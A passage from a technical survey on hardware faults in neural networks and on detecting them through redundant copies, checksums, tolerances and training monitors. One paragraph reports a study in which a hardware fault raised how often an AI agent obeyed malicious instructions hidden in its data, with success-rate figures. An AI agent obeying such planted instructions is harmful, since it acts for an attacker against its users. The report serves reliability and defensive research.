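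The researchers also compared ordinary mispredictions with the true label, but faulty runs with the network's own fault-free answer. If a network mistakes a flower for a bus and a fault then changes its answer to "flower", this counts as a safety-critical error, even though the fault has corrected the network. Measuring change this way is natural for research on fault tolerance, which is a separate matter from accuracy. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024), a review of 85 articles, avoids the word "reliability" because people in AI often use it to mean giving correct answers.

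The scoring problem affects only images the network had already misclassified. On the images it had classified correctly, the fault-free answer is the true label, and the safety-critical share was still 30–40% for CIFAR-100 and 10–38% for ImageNet. So faults do seem to cause stranger mistakes, although each network's share is based on only about 20 to 100 changed answers.

A longer version of the study, *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024), supports this. It uses three ways of grouping the ImageNet classes, for example by treating all road vehicles as one group. Depending on the network and the grouping, 5–10% of ordinary mispredictions were safety-critical, compared with 5–43% of changes caused by faults. The average gap remained large, but the ranges overlap at the lower end. The scoring and the accuracy and masking figures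 are the same as in the first study.

Strange mistakes are only slightly better evidence of a fault than ordinary ones. By the same averages, ResNet50 is about 1.2 times as likely to make a safety-critical mistake with a fault as without one. Laskar and colleagues give a baby misclassified as a snail as an example of a fault's effect, but Rahman and colleagues report the same mistake from a fault-free ResNet101.

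### How often each kind of error happens

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the network misreads 1% of them, it makes 1,080 mistakes an hour.

Engineers measure hardware failures in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues cite a target, based on ISO 26262, of fewer than 10 FIT from transient faults for the entire chip that runs a self-driving car's network. The target does not depend on the network's accuracy. The healthy network produces wrong frames about 100 billion times as often as the target allows hardware failures.

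The practical gap is smaller, because one wrong frame rarely causes an accident. The car may track an object over many frames, and neighbouring frames often contain the same mistake. If the 1,080 wrong frames came in one-second runs, there would be 36 incidents an hour, still several billion times the hardware target.

The target is also a limit, and an unprotected chip may exceed it. Li and colleagues estimated failure rates for a research accelerator called Eyeriss, scaled to a newer manufacturing process. Their figures for its memory buffers add up to about 157 FIT with one small network and about 3 FIT with a larger one. A rate of 157 FIT is one failure in about 6 million hours, so if ten million cars each drove for an hour a day with such a chip, the fleet would have one or two of these failures every day.

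### Why rare faults can still matter

The comparison so far covers transient faults, which affect a single run. But a damaged memory cell or a corrupted weight can stay in place until someone repairs or reloads it. At 30 frames a second, with one run per frame, a fault that lasts an hour affects 108,000 runs. If new faults are equally common, the share of runs with a fault is 108,000 times as high as for transient faults.

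Lasting faults can also do more harm in each run. Coalson and colleagues found that memory faults lowered video scores 2.4 to 8.6 times as much as computation faults did, although each memory fault flipped two bits and each computation fault flipped one.

*ReaLM* (2025) describes permanent hardware errors as relatively easy to detect and relies on error-correcting codes to protect memory, so its experiments cover only brief computation faults. The usual code corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. On memory protected this way, the two-bit faults in the agent and video experiments should usually raise an alarm. However, the code does not protect against an outdated weights file or a compiler bug, because the memory stores those wrong values exactly as it received them.

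A lasting fault can also cause the same mistake repeatedly. Object-tracking software can ignore a single bad frame if the next few are right, but that doesn't help when a damaged weight affects all of them. Rubey and colleagues tested this in agents. They took one fault that had made an agent follow a malicious instruction hidden in its data, and ran the damaged model on every task in the test. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, 92% of the time, up from 57%. Yet the agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the damage.

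This fault was unusually harmful because the researchers picked one that had already caused a failure. On average, randomly chosen faults hardly changed the success rate of attacks on the same model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small language model, where random bit flips occasionally caused a collapse, and flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce it. An average over thousands of faults barely reflects cases like these.

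Developers can also prepare for ordinary mispredictions in ways they can't for faults. They can measure on test images how often a car's network confuses buses with cabs, and design the car to brake for both. Tests on healthy hardware don't show which mistakes a damaged chip will cause, but running a second copy of the network on separate hardware could expose the damage.

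## Running the model more than once and comparing

Identical, deterministic copies of a model on separate hardware can reveal a damaged chip, but they make the same mispredictions. If engineers make the copies different, for example by training them separately, one may read a snowy sign correctly when the other misreads it, and comparing them reveals the mistake. However, fault-free copies will then sometimes disagree, so a mismatch no longer proves a fault.

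### Identical copies

Running everything twice doubles the hardware or the computing time, and a language model also needs deterministic settings, which slow it down. A strict comparison can also stop the system for faults that would have done no harm. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues point out that the software of a self-driving car masks many errors, so detecting all of them would often take the car out of service without making it safer. Comparing only the final answers avoids most of these alarms, but it leaves a damaged chip in use until the damage changes an answer.

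Identical copies can also fail in the same way. *SafeDM*, a hardware monitor for pairs of processor cores, deals with faults with a common cause, such as a drop in supply voltage that reaches both cores at once. If both cores are in exactly the same state when the voltage drops, both results can be corrupted identically and still match. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* covers a similar risk in driving systems. These systems run object detection twice on one GPU for efficiency, so a single fault could cause the same error in both runs. Engineers can start one run slightly later or assign the two runs to different cores. This changes when and where the chip does each calculation but not the result, so a bitwise comparison still works.

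### Comparing by meaning

Once the copies differ in a way that affects the numbers, engineers need a semantic comparison, which checks whether two outputs mean the same thing. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A program can compare two such lists like this:

1. It discards every box with a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.5.
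2. It pairs up boxes from the two lists that overlap enough. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
3. It checks that the boxes in each pair have the same class.
4. It counts a disagreement for every box that has no partner or whose partner has a different class.
5. With two copies, the system raises an alarm or takes the more cautious reading. With three, it can keep the objects that at least two copies report.

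For instance, two 100-pixel square boxes offset horizontally by 20 pixels share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so their intersection over union is 0.67. For two 30-pixel square boxes with the same offset, it is 0.2. A program with a threshold of 0.5 treats the large boxes as one object and the small ones as two.

These thresholds cause both false alarms and missed faults. Two fault-free copies may give the same pedestrian confidences of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively, and the program then reports a disagreement because only one box passed the threshold. A fault that moves the large box by 20 pixels goes unnoticed, even if the shift changes whether the person appears to be on the kerb or in the road. Loosening the thresholds reduces false alarms but hides more faults.

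Engineers can also ignore differences that don't matter for the task. *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) describes a software tool from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center that merges cars, buses, trucks and motorbikes into a single "vehicle" class, so a run that reports a bus agrees with one that reports a truck.

Text is harder to compare. A bitwise comparison treats "Queens, New York" and "New York City" as different birthplaces for Feynman, while a person would accept both. For longer answers, engineers often use another language model to judge whether two texts agree, but that model makes mistakes too.

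### Altering the input

The Barcelona group's method, described in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, makes the copies differ without training a second network. Each copy receives a slightly altered input, for example with a little random noise added. This changes the calculations inside the network but should not change which objects it finds. The method is meant to protect against both random hardware faults and the model's own inaccuracies.

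The group's tool does this for YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. It offers 17 alterations, including blurring, mirroring and rotating the picture. In one example with three runs, the model processes the original picture, a mirrored version and a version shifted to the right. The program then reverses the mirroring and the shift so that the boxes line up, and merges the three lists of boxes by voting, averaging or taking the maximum.

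The merging rule determines which errors remain in the final output. If a fault in one of three runs creates a car that isn't there, with a confidence of 0.9, and the other two runs report nothing, a majority vote removes the car. Averaging also removes it if a missing box counts as zero, because the average confidence is 0.3 and the tool's default threshold is 0.5. Taking the maximum keeps it. But voting and averaging would also remove a real pedestrian that one run detects with a confidence of 0.9 and the other two miss, because the numbers are the same. None of these rules can distinguish a false detection from a real object that only one run detected. They also produce a merged answer without raising an alarm, so a system that needs to detect faults has to record the disagreement separately.

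For testing, the tool can inject a fault into a single run, or imitate a common-cause fault by injecting one into the same operation in every run. Because the runs process different pictures, a common-cause fault is less likely to give them all the same wrong answer.

Software testers call a rule such as "mirroring the picture should mirror the boxes" a *metamorphic relation*. *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to redundant systems more generally. The rule has to hold for the task. Mirroring works for detecting cars, but it turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, so a sign reader would have to swap the two classes before comparing. Flipping a street scene upside down is also a poor choice for a network that learned from upright cars, because the network may miss some upside-down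 cars even without a fault.

All the runs use the same weights, which limits the mispredictions this method can expose. A mistake that depends on a few pixels may disappear when the picture shifts slightly, but a network that has never learned what a snow-covered sign looks like will probably misread every version of the picture. An outdated weights file or a compiler bug also affects every run.

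### Alternating camera frames

Driving systems already receive varied inputs because their cameras take many pictures a second. DiverseAV, by Jha and colleagues, uses this variation by running two copies of the same driving program on one processor and sending camera frames to each in turn. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene but contain different bits. For example, when a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96, its binary value changes from 01011111 to 01100000, so six bits change in each of its three colour channels. In KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, the median pixel changed in 8 of its 24 bits between frames, while the median object moved only 5 pixels.

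DiverseAV compares the two copies' throttle, brake and steering commands, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a limit learned from three long simulated drives. Each copy processes half the frames, so the two together need about as much computation as one ordinary copy. Average GPU use rose from 14% to 15%, although memory use doubled. Full duplication would require a second processor. A permanent fault in the shared processor can affect both copies, but it will probably corrupt their commands differently because their inputs differ.

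Jha and colleagues tested the system in three simulated emergencies, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. They ran 3,039 simulations, each with a GPU fault. About half the faults were transient, and the rest were permanent and corrupted every use of one type of instruction. About 12% of the runs crashed or hung, which the surrounding software detects anyway. In 37 runs, the car had an accident or strayed at least 2 metres from its normal path. DiverseAV detected 87% of these dangerous runs, and 87% of its alarms were for dangerous runs. A simpler method, which looked for unusual changes in the commands of a single copy, detected 52%, and only 17% of its alarms were for dangerous runs.

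The other 13% of DiverseAV's alarms also correctly detected faults, but those faults did not endanger the car. The system raised no alarms in 150 runs without a fault, which is encouraging, but each run covered only 30 to 60 seconds of driving, for a total of at most two and a half hours. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of slightly more than one false alarm an hour.

The tests of DiverseAV deliberately excluded mispredictions. DiverseAV would probably miss most of them, since both copies apply the same network to nearly the same pictures. If the network doesn't recognise an overturned truck in one frame, it probably won't recognise it in the next one either.

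### When two networks are each wrong 5% of the time

Training separate networks should expose more mispredictions, but the benefit depends on how often the networks are wrong on the same inputs. Take two networks that answer a yes-or-no question and are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the formula for the general case. With an error rate $p$ for each network and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, it is

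$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

A correlation of 0 means that one network's errors don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both networks are wrong on exactly the same inputs. If each network is wrong on 5% of inputs and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 3.1% of inputs. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens on 2 × (5% − 3.1%) = 3.8% of inputs.

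| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93.1% |
| Disagree | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3.1% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 0.28% | 3.2% |
| Share of one network's mistakes that the other also makes | 5% | 62% |

The correlated pair gives a wrong answer without warning about twelve times as often as the independent pair, but it looks more dependable to anyone who only counts disagreements, because it disagrees less than half as often. Agreement between its two answers still reduces the chance of error from 5% to 3.2%. If the errors were independent, agreement would reduce it to 0.28%.

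The last row of the table, the share of one network's mistakes that the other also makes, equals $p + \rho(1-p)$. As the networks become more accurate, $p$ approaches zero and this share approaches $\rho$. If the correlation stays at 0.6, the share never falls below 60%, however rare mistakes become.

Comparing answers works worst on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. When two networks choose among 1,000 classes, they may make different mistakes on the same picture, and the mismatch still shows that at least one of them is wrong.

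Adding a third network does not necessarily make wrong answers rarer. If three independent networks are each wrong on 5% of inputs and the system takes a majority vote, it is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens on about 0.73% of inputs. Two such networks that give no answer when they disagree are wrong on only 0.25%, but they leave 9.5% of inputs unanswered. The benefit of the third network is that the system always has an answer to a yes-or-no question. A car that can safely slow down and wait may do better with two networks, while an aircraft that is landing may need three.

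### Why separate networks share mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small image classifiers trained on handwritten letters or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the training data, the design and the method of setting the initial weights. Changing the design or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation. Training the networks on separate halves of the data reduced it from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs, but also reduced average accuracy, from 91% to 90% and from 72% to 66%. When all three factors differed, the correlation was still about 0.6, the value used in the example above.

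These networks were very simple and often wrong, so the exact value may not apply to a car's vision system. But the experiment by Summers and Dinneen suggests something similar for another kind of classifier. Any two of their networks were each wrong on about 10% of images and disagreed on about 10.7%. Two networks always disagree on an image that only one of them gets wrong, so such images make up at most 10.7% of the total. Both networks were therefore wrong on at least 4.6% of images, compared with 1% if their errors had been independent.

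The two networks' errors were most correlated where the networks were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues divided the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was nearly 1.0 in the most certain group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. Confident mistakes are rare, so the high figure is based on few examples, and mislabelled test images could account for some of them. Still, if the pattern holds, rejecting low-confidence outputs would mostly remove mistakes that a second network could have exposed and leave those that both networks make.

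The researchers then tried to make the networks differ by adding a training penalty when one network considered the other's wrong answer likely. A light penalty reduced the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and made the networks' combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate. A heavy penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but largely because the networks made many more mistakes, with average accuracy falling from 91% to about 72%. Showing each network a 3D digit from a different angle, to simulate different sensors, worked better but still did not make the errors independent.

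Engineers met the same problem in ordinary software. Chen and Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares the results. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the experiment, in which 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a program that decides when to launch an interceptor missile, without communicating. Most of the programs failed on some inputs, and they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. A few types of mistake accounted for most of these joint failures. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and some inputs are harder to handle. Both explanations plausibly apply to networks trained on similar data.

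Hatton later argued that several versions can still make a system more reliable even if their failures are not independent, which is consistent with the fall from 5% to 3.2% in the example above. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) applies the idea to a car's vision system. It combines several models with *rejuvenation*, which in software engineering means restarting or reloading a component before it fails. In a driving simulator, this combination made the system's outputs correct more often despite faults and cyberattacks. Reloading a model can remove a corrupted weight, but it does not correct a mistake that all the models learned.

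Even if two networks were nearly independent, engineers would struggle to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a car's vision system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. With two fully independent networks, engineers could test each one to a lower standard and multiply the failure rates, which reduces the best-case figure to about 52 million frames. But a correlation of 0.01 between the networks raises it to at least 15 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore would take roughly as many frames as testing the whole system directly.

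### Correlated errors in language models

For language models, an obvious way to get varied copies is to ask models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

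Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated people would tend to choose the same ones. However, the overlap was greater between models from the same company and between models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and size, so comparison may not become more effective as models improve.

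*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two wrong models give the same answer, and also how often both models are wrong when at least one is. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of questions with at least one wrong answer on which a comparison misses the error. For the yes-or-no networks above, two wrong answers always match, so the second rate alone gives this share. It is 2.6% with independent errors (0.25% out of 9.75%) and 45% at a correlation of 0.6 (3.1% out of 6.9%).

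More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to the models failing together, which is probably part of the reason. But an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one, so the 87% figure is clearer evidence of shared mistakes.

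The same 15 models could be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting. At least one of them was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would accept a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions. But it would reject a question whenever even one model disagreed, including when the other 14 were right, and it would take 15 times as much computation as running one model.

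Different models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But events surprise human forecasters too, and the correlation between their errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

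Shared mistakes also affect systems in which one model checks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

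### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If two identical, deterministic copies of a model give different outputs for the same input, a fault has occurred. If the outputs match, there may still be a masked fault, a fault that both copies share, or a misprediction.

When varied copies disagree on a question with only one right answer, at least one copy is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which one or why. Suppose the two correlated networks run on chips where one run in a million has a fault, and 1% of faults change the answer. Faults then cause a disagreement on about one input in 50 million, while the networks' own mistakes cause a disagreement on one input in 26, so only about one disagreement in two million is due to a fault.

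A disagreement also barely changes the odds that a fault is present. If one of the two runs has a fault, and the fault has a 1% chance of changing the answer whether or not the networks already disagreed, the chance of a disagreement rises from 3.8% to about 4.7%. A disagreement is therefore about 1.24 times as likely with the fault as without it, which is similar to the ratios for a single wrong answer in the earlier experiments. In practice, comparing runs is easier because nobody needs to know the right answer to notice a disagreement.

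Engineers who have saved the input can investigate further by replaying it, as long as each copy is deterministic:

1. They run the same copy again on the same chip. If the output changes, a transient fault probably affected one of the two runs.
2. If the output stays the same, they reload the weights from a trusted file and run the copy on another chip of the same type. A change now suggests lasting damage to the original chip or to the weights in its memory.
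3. If the output is still the same, the cause is either a misprediction or a fault that every copy shares, such as a compiler bug.

Replaying a run to find the cause of a disagreement takes time that a moving car may not have, so the car has to respond before anyone knows the cause. Replaying also cannot separate a misprediction from a compiler bug, because both recur on every run. To tell them apart, engineers need to run the same weights on a separate implementation that they trust. The two implementations' results will differ in the last digits even when neither has a fault, so engineers have to decide how large a difference to accept.

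## Checking the arithmetic within a tolerance

Engineers can also check whether a chip did its calculations correctly, without asking whether the network's answer is right. If the network misreads a snowy sign but the chip's arithmetic was correct, the calculation passes the check, so the network's own mistakes cause no false alarms. Rounding can still cause them, so engineers set a *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference that a check accepts as legitimate.

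### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In 1984, Huang and Abraham published a cheap way to check it, now known as algorithm-based fault tolerance. If $C = AB$, each entry of $C$ is $c_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik} b_{kj}$. Adding up column $j$ of $C$ and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_i c_{ij} = \sum_i \sum_k a_{ik} b_{kj} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big) b_{kj}$$

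The bracket on the right is the sum of column $k$ of $A$. Multiplying the column sums of $A$ by $B$ must therefore give the column sums of $AB$. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The column sums of $A$ are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by $B$ gives 4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72, which match the column sums of the product. If a fault changes the 50 to 54, the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72, and the test fails. The equivalent test on rows fails for the second row, also by 4. Together, the two tests locate the wrong entry, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

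For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the column test about 50 million, or less than 0.1% as many. The overhead is larger in practice. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) reports an average of 12% on an AI chip, compared with more than 200% for duplicating the multiplication. *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers raised a chip's throughput by up to 60% by running it faster than its rated speed and relying on checksums to catch the resulting errors.

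The test covers only the multiplication. If a weight in $A$ is already wrong, column sums computed from $A$ still satisfy the equation. Engineers can catch this by computing the sums once from a trusted weights file and storing them, but an outdated file with its own matching sums would still pass. The equation also holds only for linear operations, so it doesn't cover steps such as ReLU.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

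The two sides of the equation add the same terms in different orders, so they usually differ slightly even when the chip has no fault. The textbook limit on this difference is about $Ku$, where $K$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. This limit is valid only if $Ku$ is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, points out that for $K$ = 4,096, $Ku$ is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with bfloat16. The bfloat16 limit is useless because it would allow an error of 3,200%.

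Khosla therefore measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications, or about 80 million row sums. He then fitted a curve to the largest differences to find a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. This is an extrapolation, because that rate means about one false alarm per four billion row sums, many more than he measured.

Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished products. The test caught 76% of flips in the exponent and 78% of flips in the sign. It caught only 5% of flips in the upper bits of the mantissa (the part of the number that holds its digits) and none in the lowest three. It also never caught four low bits flipped at once. Khosla had set a goal of catching 90% of exponent flips before collecting data, and reports the result as a failure.

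A tighter tolerance would catch more faults but cause more false alarms. A language model with 196 linear layers does at least 196 multiplications per token, so even one false alarm per million multiplications would mean one about every 5,100 tokens. Engineers could replay the multiplication after each alarm to see whether a transient fault caused it, as they would when two copies disagree.

A check can also miss faults because of how it makes the comparison. An earlier version of Khosla's test combined all the row sums into one number, and it missed all 1,800 sign and mantissa faults. Exponent flips can also produce special values such as NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is greater than the tolerance returns false, so a carelessly written check misses some of the most extreme errors. Khosla's analysis contained this mistake, which had lowered some measured detection rates by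 up to 14 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from the averages and extremes of the numbers being multiplied. For bfloat16, their tolerances were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an older method. They had no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. On moderately sized matrices, they caught every bit flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit, where a flip doubles or halves the value.

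They also found that comparing the sums before the kernel rounds its 32-bit results to 16 bits allows a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller, but engineers have to modify the kernel to do this.

Checksums have done worse on hardware that was actually faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of *silent data corruption*, meaning they computed wrong values without any hardware or software alarm. According to Khosla, a checksum test with 32-bit numbers flagged no corruption on 14 of them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors too small to exceed the tolerance. The faults may instead have been outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Three of the servers showed no corruption in one of the team's other experiments, so there may sometimes have been nothing to flag.

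### Range checks and stored test inputs

A simpler check is whether each value inside the network is within a plausible range. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of three inputs between 0 and 1, with weights 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75. The result must be between −0.25 and 1.25. The check detects the error if a flipped exponent bit turns the result into 10³⁰, but it misses a change from 0.4 to 0.9. Engineers can set narrower limits by recording the values that occur on ordinary inputs, but an unusual but legitimate picture may then cause a false alarm.

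The number format affects how much a range check can exclude. A check that accepts only values between −0.5 and 0.5 still accepts about half of all 32-bit floating-point bit patterns. A fixed-point format spaces its numbers evenly, so if its range is −128 to 128, the same check accepts only 0.4% of them.

Engineers can also test the system periodically on stored inputs. They run a few inputs through a fault-free copy of the network and save the internal values, then later run the same inputs through the system in use and compare. The copy's answers don't have to be right, because the test only checks whether the system still computes what the copy did. Comparing internal values catches more faults than comparing final answers, since most faults leave the answer unchanged.

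Running ten stored inputs after every 10,000 camera frames would add 0.1% to the computation. The test can reveal a corrupted weight, because the weight is still wrong when the next test runs. At 30 frames a second, however, the tests would be more than five minutes apart, and the car would use the damaged network in the meantime. The tests would also miss a transient fault that occurred between them, because it would be gone before the next test ran.

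The cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues uses a test of this kind. Each server briefly trains a small language model, and the provider compares the results with stored values. The runs are deterministic, so no tolerance is necessary, and the 15 healthy servers in the study all produced identical results. But the provider can test a server only when no customer is using it, and some of the faulty servers passed at first and started to fail after being used for training. Some servers also had no errors most of the time and corruption that came in bursts, so a short test between bursts would miss it.

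### Faults no larger than a rounding difference

Stricter checks are possible for models that use 8-bit integers, like those in Chen's comparison of two kernels, because integer sums are exact. A linear layer in such a model works like this:

1. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. The result is exact unless the total becomes too large to fit.
2. It converts the total to a floating-point number, which is also exact for totals up to about 16.8 million.
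3. It multiplies the number by two scale factors, one for the layer's input and one for its weights.
4. It rounds the result to bfloat16.

Only the last two steps involve rounding. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) tested how well seven checks detect faults in this process. One checks that two kernels received the same inputs, and three others cover the integer sums. A fifth compares the final outputs and accepts a difference of one bfloat16 *spacing*, the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. A stricter check requires exactly equal outputs, but applies only when all the scale factors are powers of two. The seventh concerns the choice of tokens, so an experiment on single layers could not measure it.

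Chen took real inputs from all 196 linear layers of the language model Qwen3-1.7B and ran each layer with and without an injected fault. The nine kinds of fault included a control that changed nothing. Most faults affected one output value, 1% of the values, or all of them. Chen ran every test with both ordinary and power-of-two scale factors, which made 8,232 cases in total.

| Injected fault | Cases | Cases caught |
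|---|---|---|
| Scale factors rounded to bfloat16 too early | 1,176 | 0 |
| Extra rounding between the two scale multiplications | 1,176 | 0 |
| Scale factors multiplied in a different order | 1,176 | 0 |
| Scale factor applied inside the sum | 1,176 | 0 |
| Final result cut off instead of rounded | 1,176 | 494 |
| Integer total too large to fit | 392 | 392 |
| Integer total too large to convert exactly | 392 | 392 |
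| Different inputs to the two runs | 1,176 | 1,176 |
| No change (control) | 392 | 0 |

The study reports no false alarms and no missed alarms, but it counts these against Chen's predictions of which checks would respond to which faults. An undetected fault didn't count as a missed alarm if Chen had predicted that the check would miss it. Chen also corrected three predictions after a trial on two layers, and all three improved the score. The predictions don't affect the control result or the main finding, which is that four of the five faults in the scaling and rounding steps always went undetected. Many of those cases were harmless because the fault left every output value unchanged. But the first three faults in the table changed the output in 1,092 cases, and the checks missed all of them.

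A tolerance check can miss some faults because they move a value by at most one spacing between neighbouring numbers, and healthy kernels can differ by that much too. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose two healthy kernels calculate 1.0039062 and 1.0039063 before the final rounding. The halfway point is 1.00390625, so the first result rounds to 1 and the second to 1.0078125. The check therefore has to accept a difference of one spacing. If a faulty kernel calculates 1.006 and cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding, it outputs 1 instead of 1.0078125, and the check accepts that too.

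Multiplying the scale factors in a different order is a fault only if the specification fixes the order, since two correct kernels may use different ones. Cutting off digits is a clearer defect. With ordinary scale factors, it changed the output in 478 cases and was never caught. The check in this study measures only the largest difference, but counting the differences might reveal the defect. In Chen's earlier comparison of integer kernels, only a few values per million differed, whereas a kernel that always cuts off digits would change about half of the values.

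### Making exact equality a fair test

Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, just as multiplying a decimal number by 100 only moves the decimal point. If all the scale factors are powers of two, scaling causes no rounding, except for extremely large or small values. The only rounding left is the final one, so two correct kernels must agree exactly and the tolerance can be zero.

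Chen built versions of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights, using power-of-two scale factors for the weights. The number of layers on which two widely used kernels agreed exactly rose from 8 of 196 to all 196 in the smallest model and from 10 of 252 to all 252 in the 8-billion-weight model. All three models then generated the same text with both kernels for all eight test prompts, whereas none of the texts had matched with ordinary scale factors.

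The change had little effect on quality. Chen measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose by 0.32% in the smallest model, fell by 0.28% in the middle one and rose by 0.48% in the largest. Only the last difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

An earlier attempt raised perplexity by 157% because it rounded the scale factors to powers of two without recalculating the stored weights. For example, a weight of 0.9 with a scale factor of 0.01 is stored as 90. The power of two nearest to 0.01 is 1/128, and 90/128 is only 0.70. Storing 115 instead brings the weight back to about 0.90.

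With power-of-two scale factors, the exact check caught cut-off digits in all 494 cases where they changed the output. It did not catch early or extra rounding of the scale factors, but Chen notes that this rounding no longer has any effect, because it leaves powers of two unchanged. After this experiment, Chen withdrew an earlier claim that the set of checks could decide whether two kernels are interchangeable. The evidence covers one family of models and one pair of kernels.

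### Corruption during training

Training a large model can use thousands of chips for months, so even rare faults become likely. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

Engineers normally follow training through the *loss*, a measure of the model's prediction errors. The loss is a poor fault detector because it also fluctuates in healthy runs. Ma and colleagues found that the loss on the faulty servers stayed close to that on a healthy server, while the weights gradually drifted away from the healthy server's weights. Some faulty servers did cause sudden spikes in the loss when the team used them to fine-tune existing models.

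In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's matrix-multiplication instructions while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Each training step has a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the *gradient*, or how each weight should change. Faults in the forward pass sometimes caused small loss spikes that looked like part of normal training. Faults in the backward pass did more damage because they directly affected the weight updates.

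Their detector therefore monitors the updates. At each step $t$, it calculates the typical size of the update in each group of weights and records the largest, $R_t$. It raises an alarm if

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

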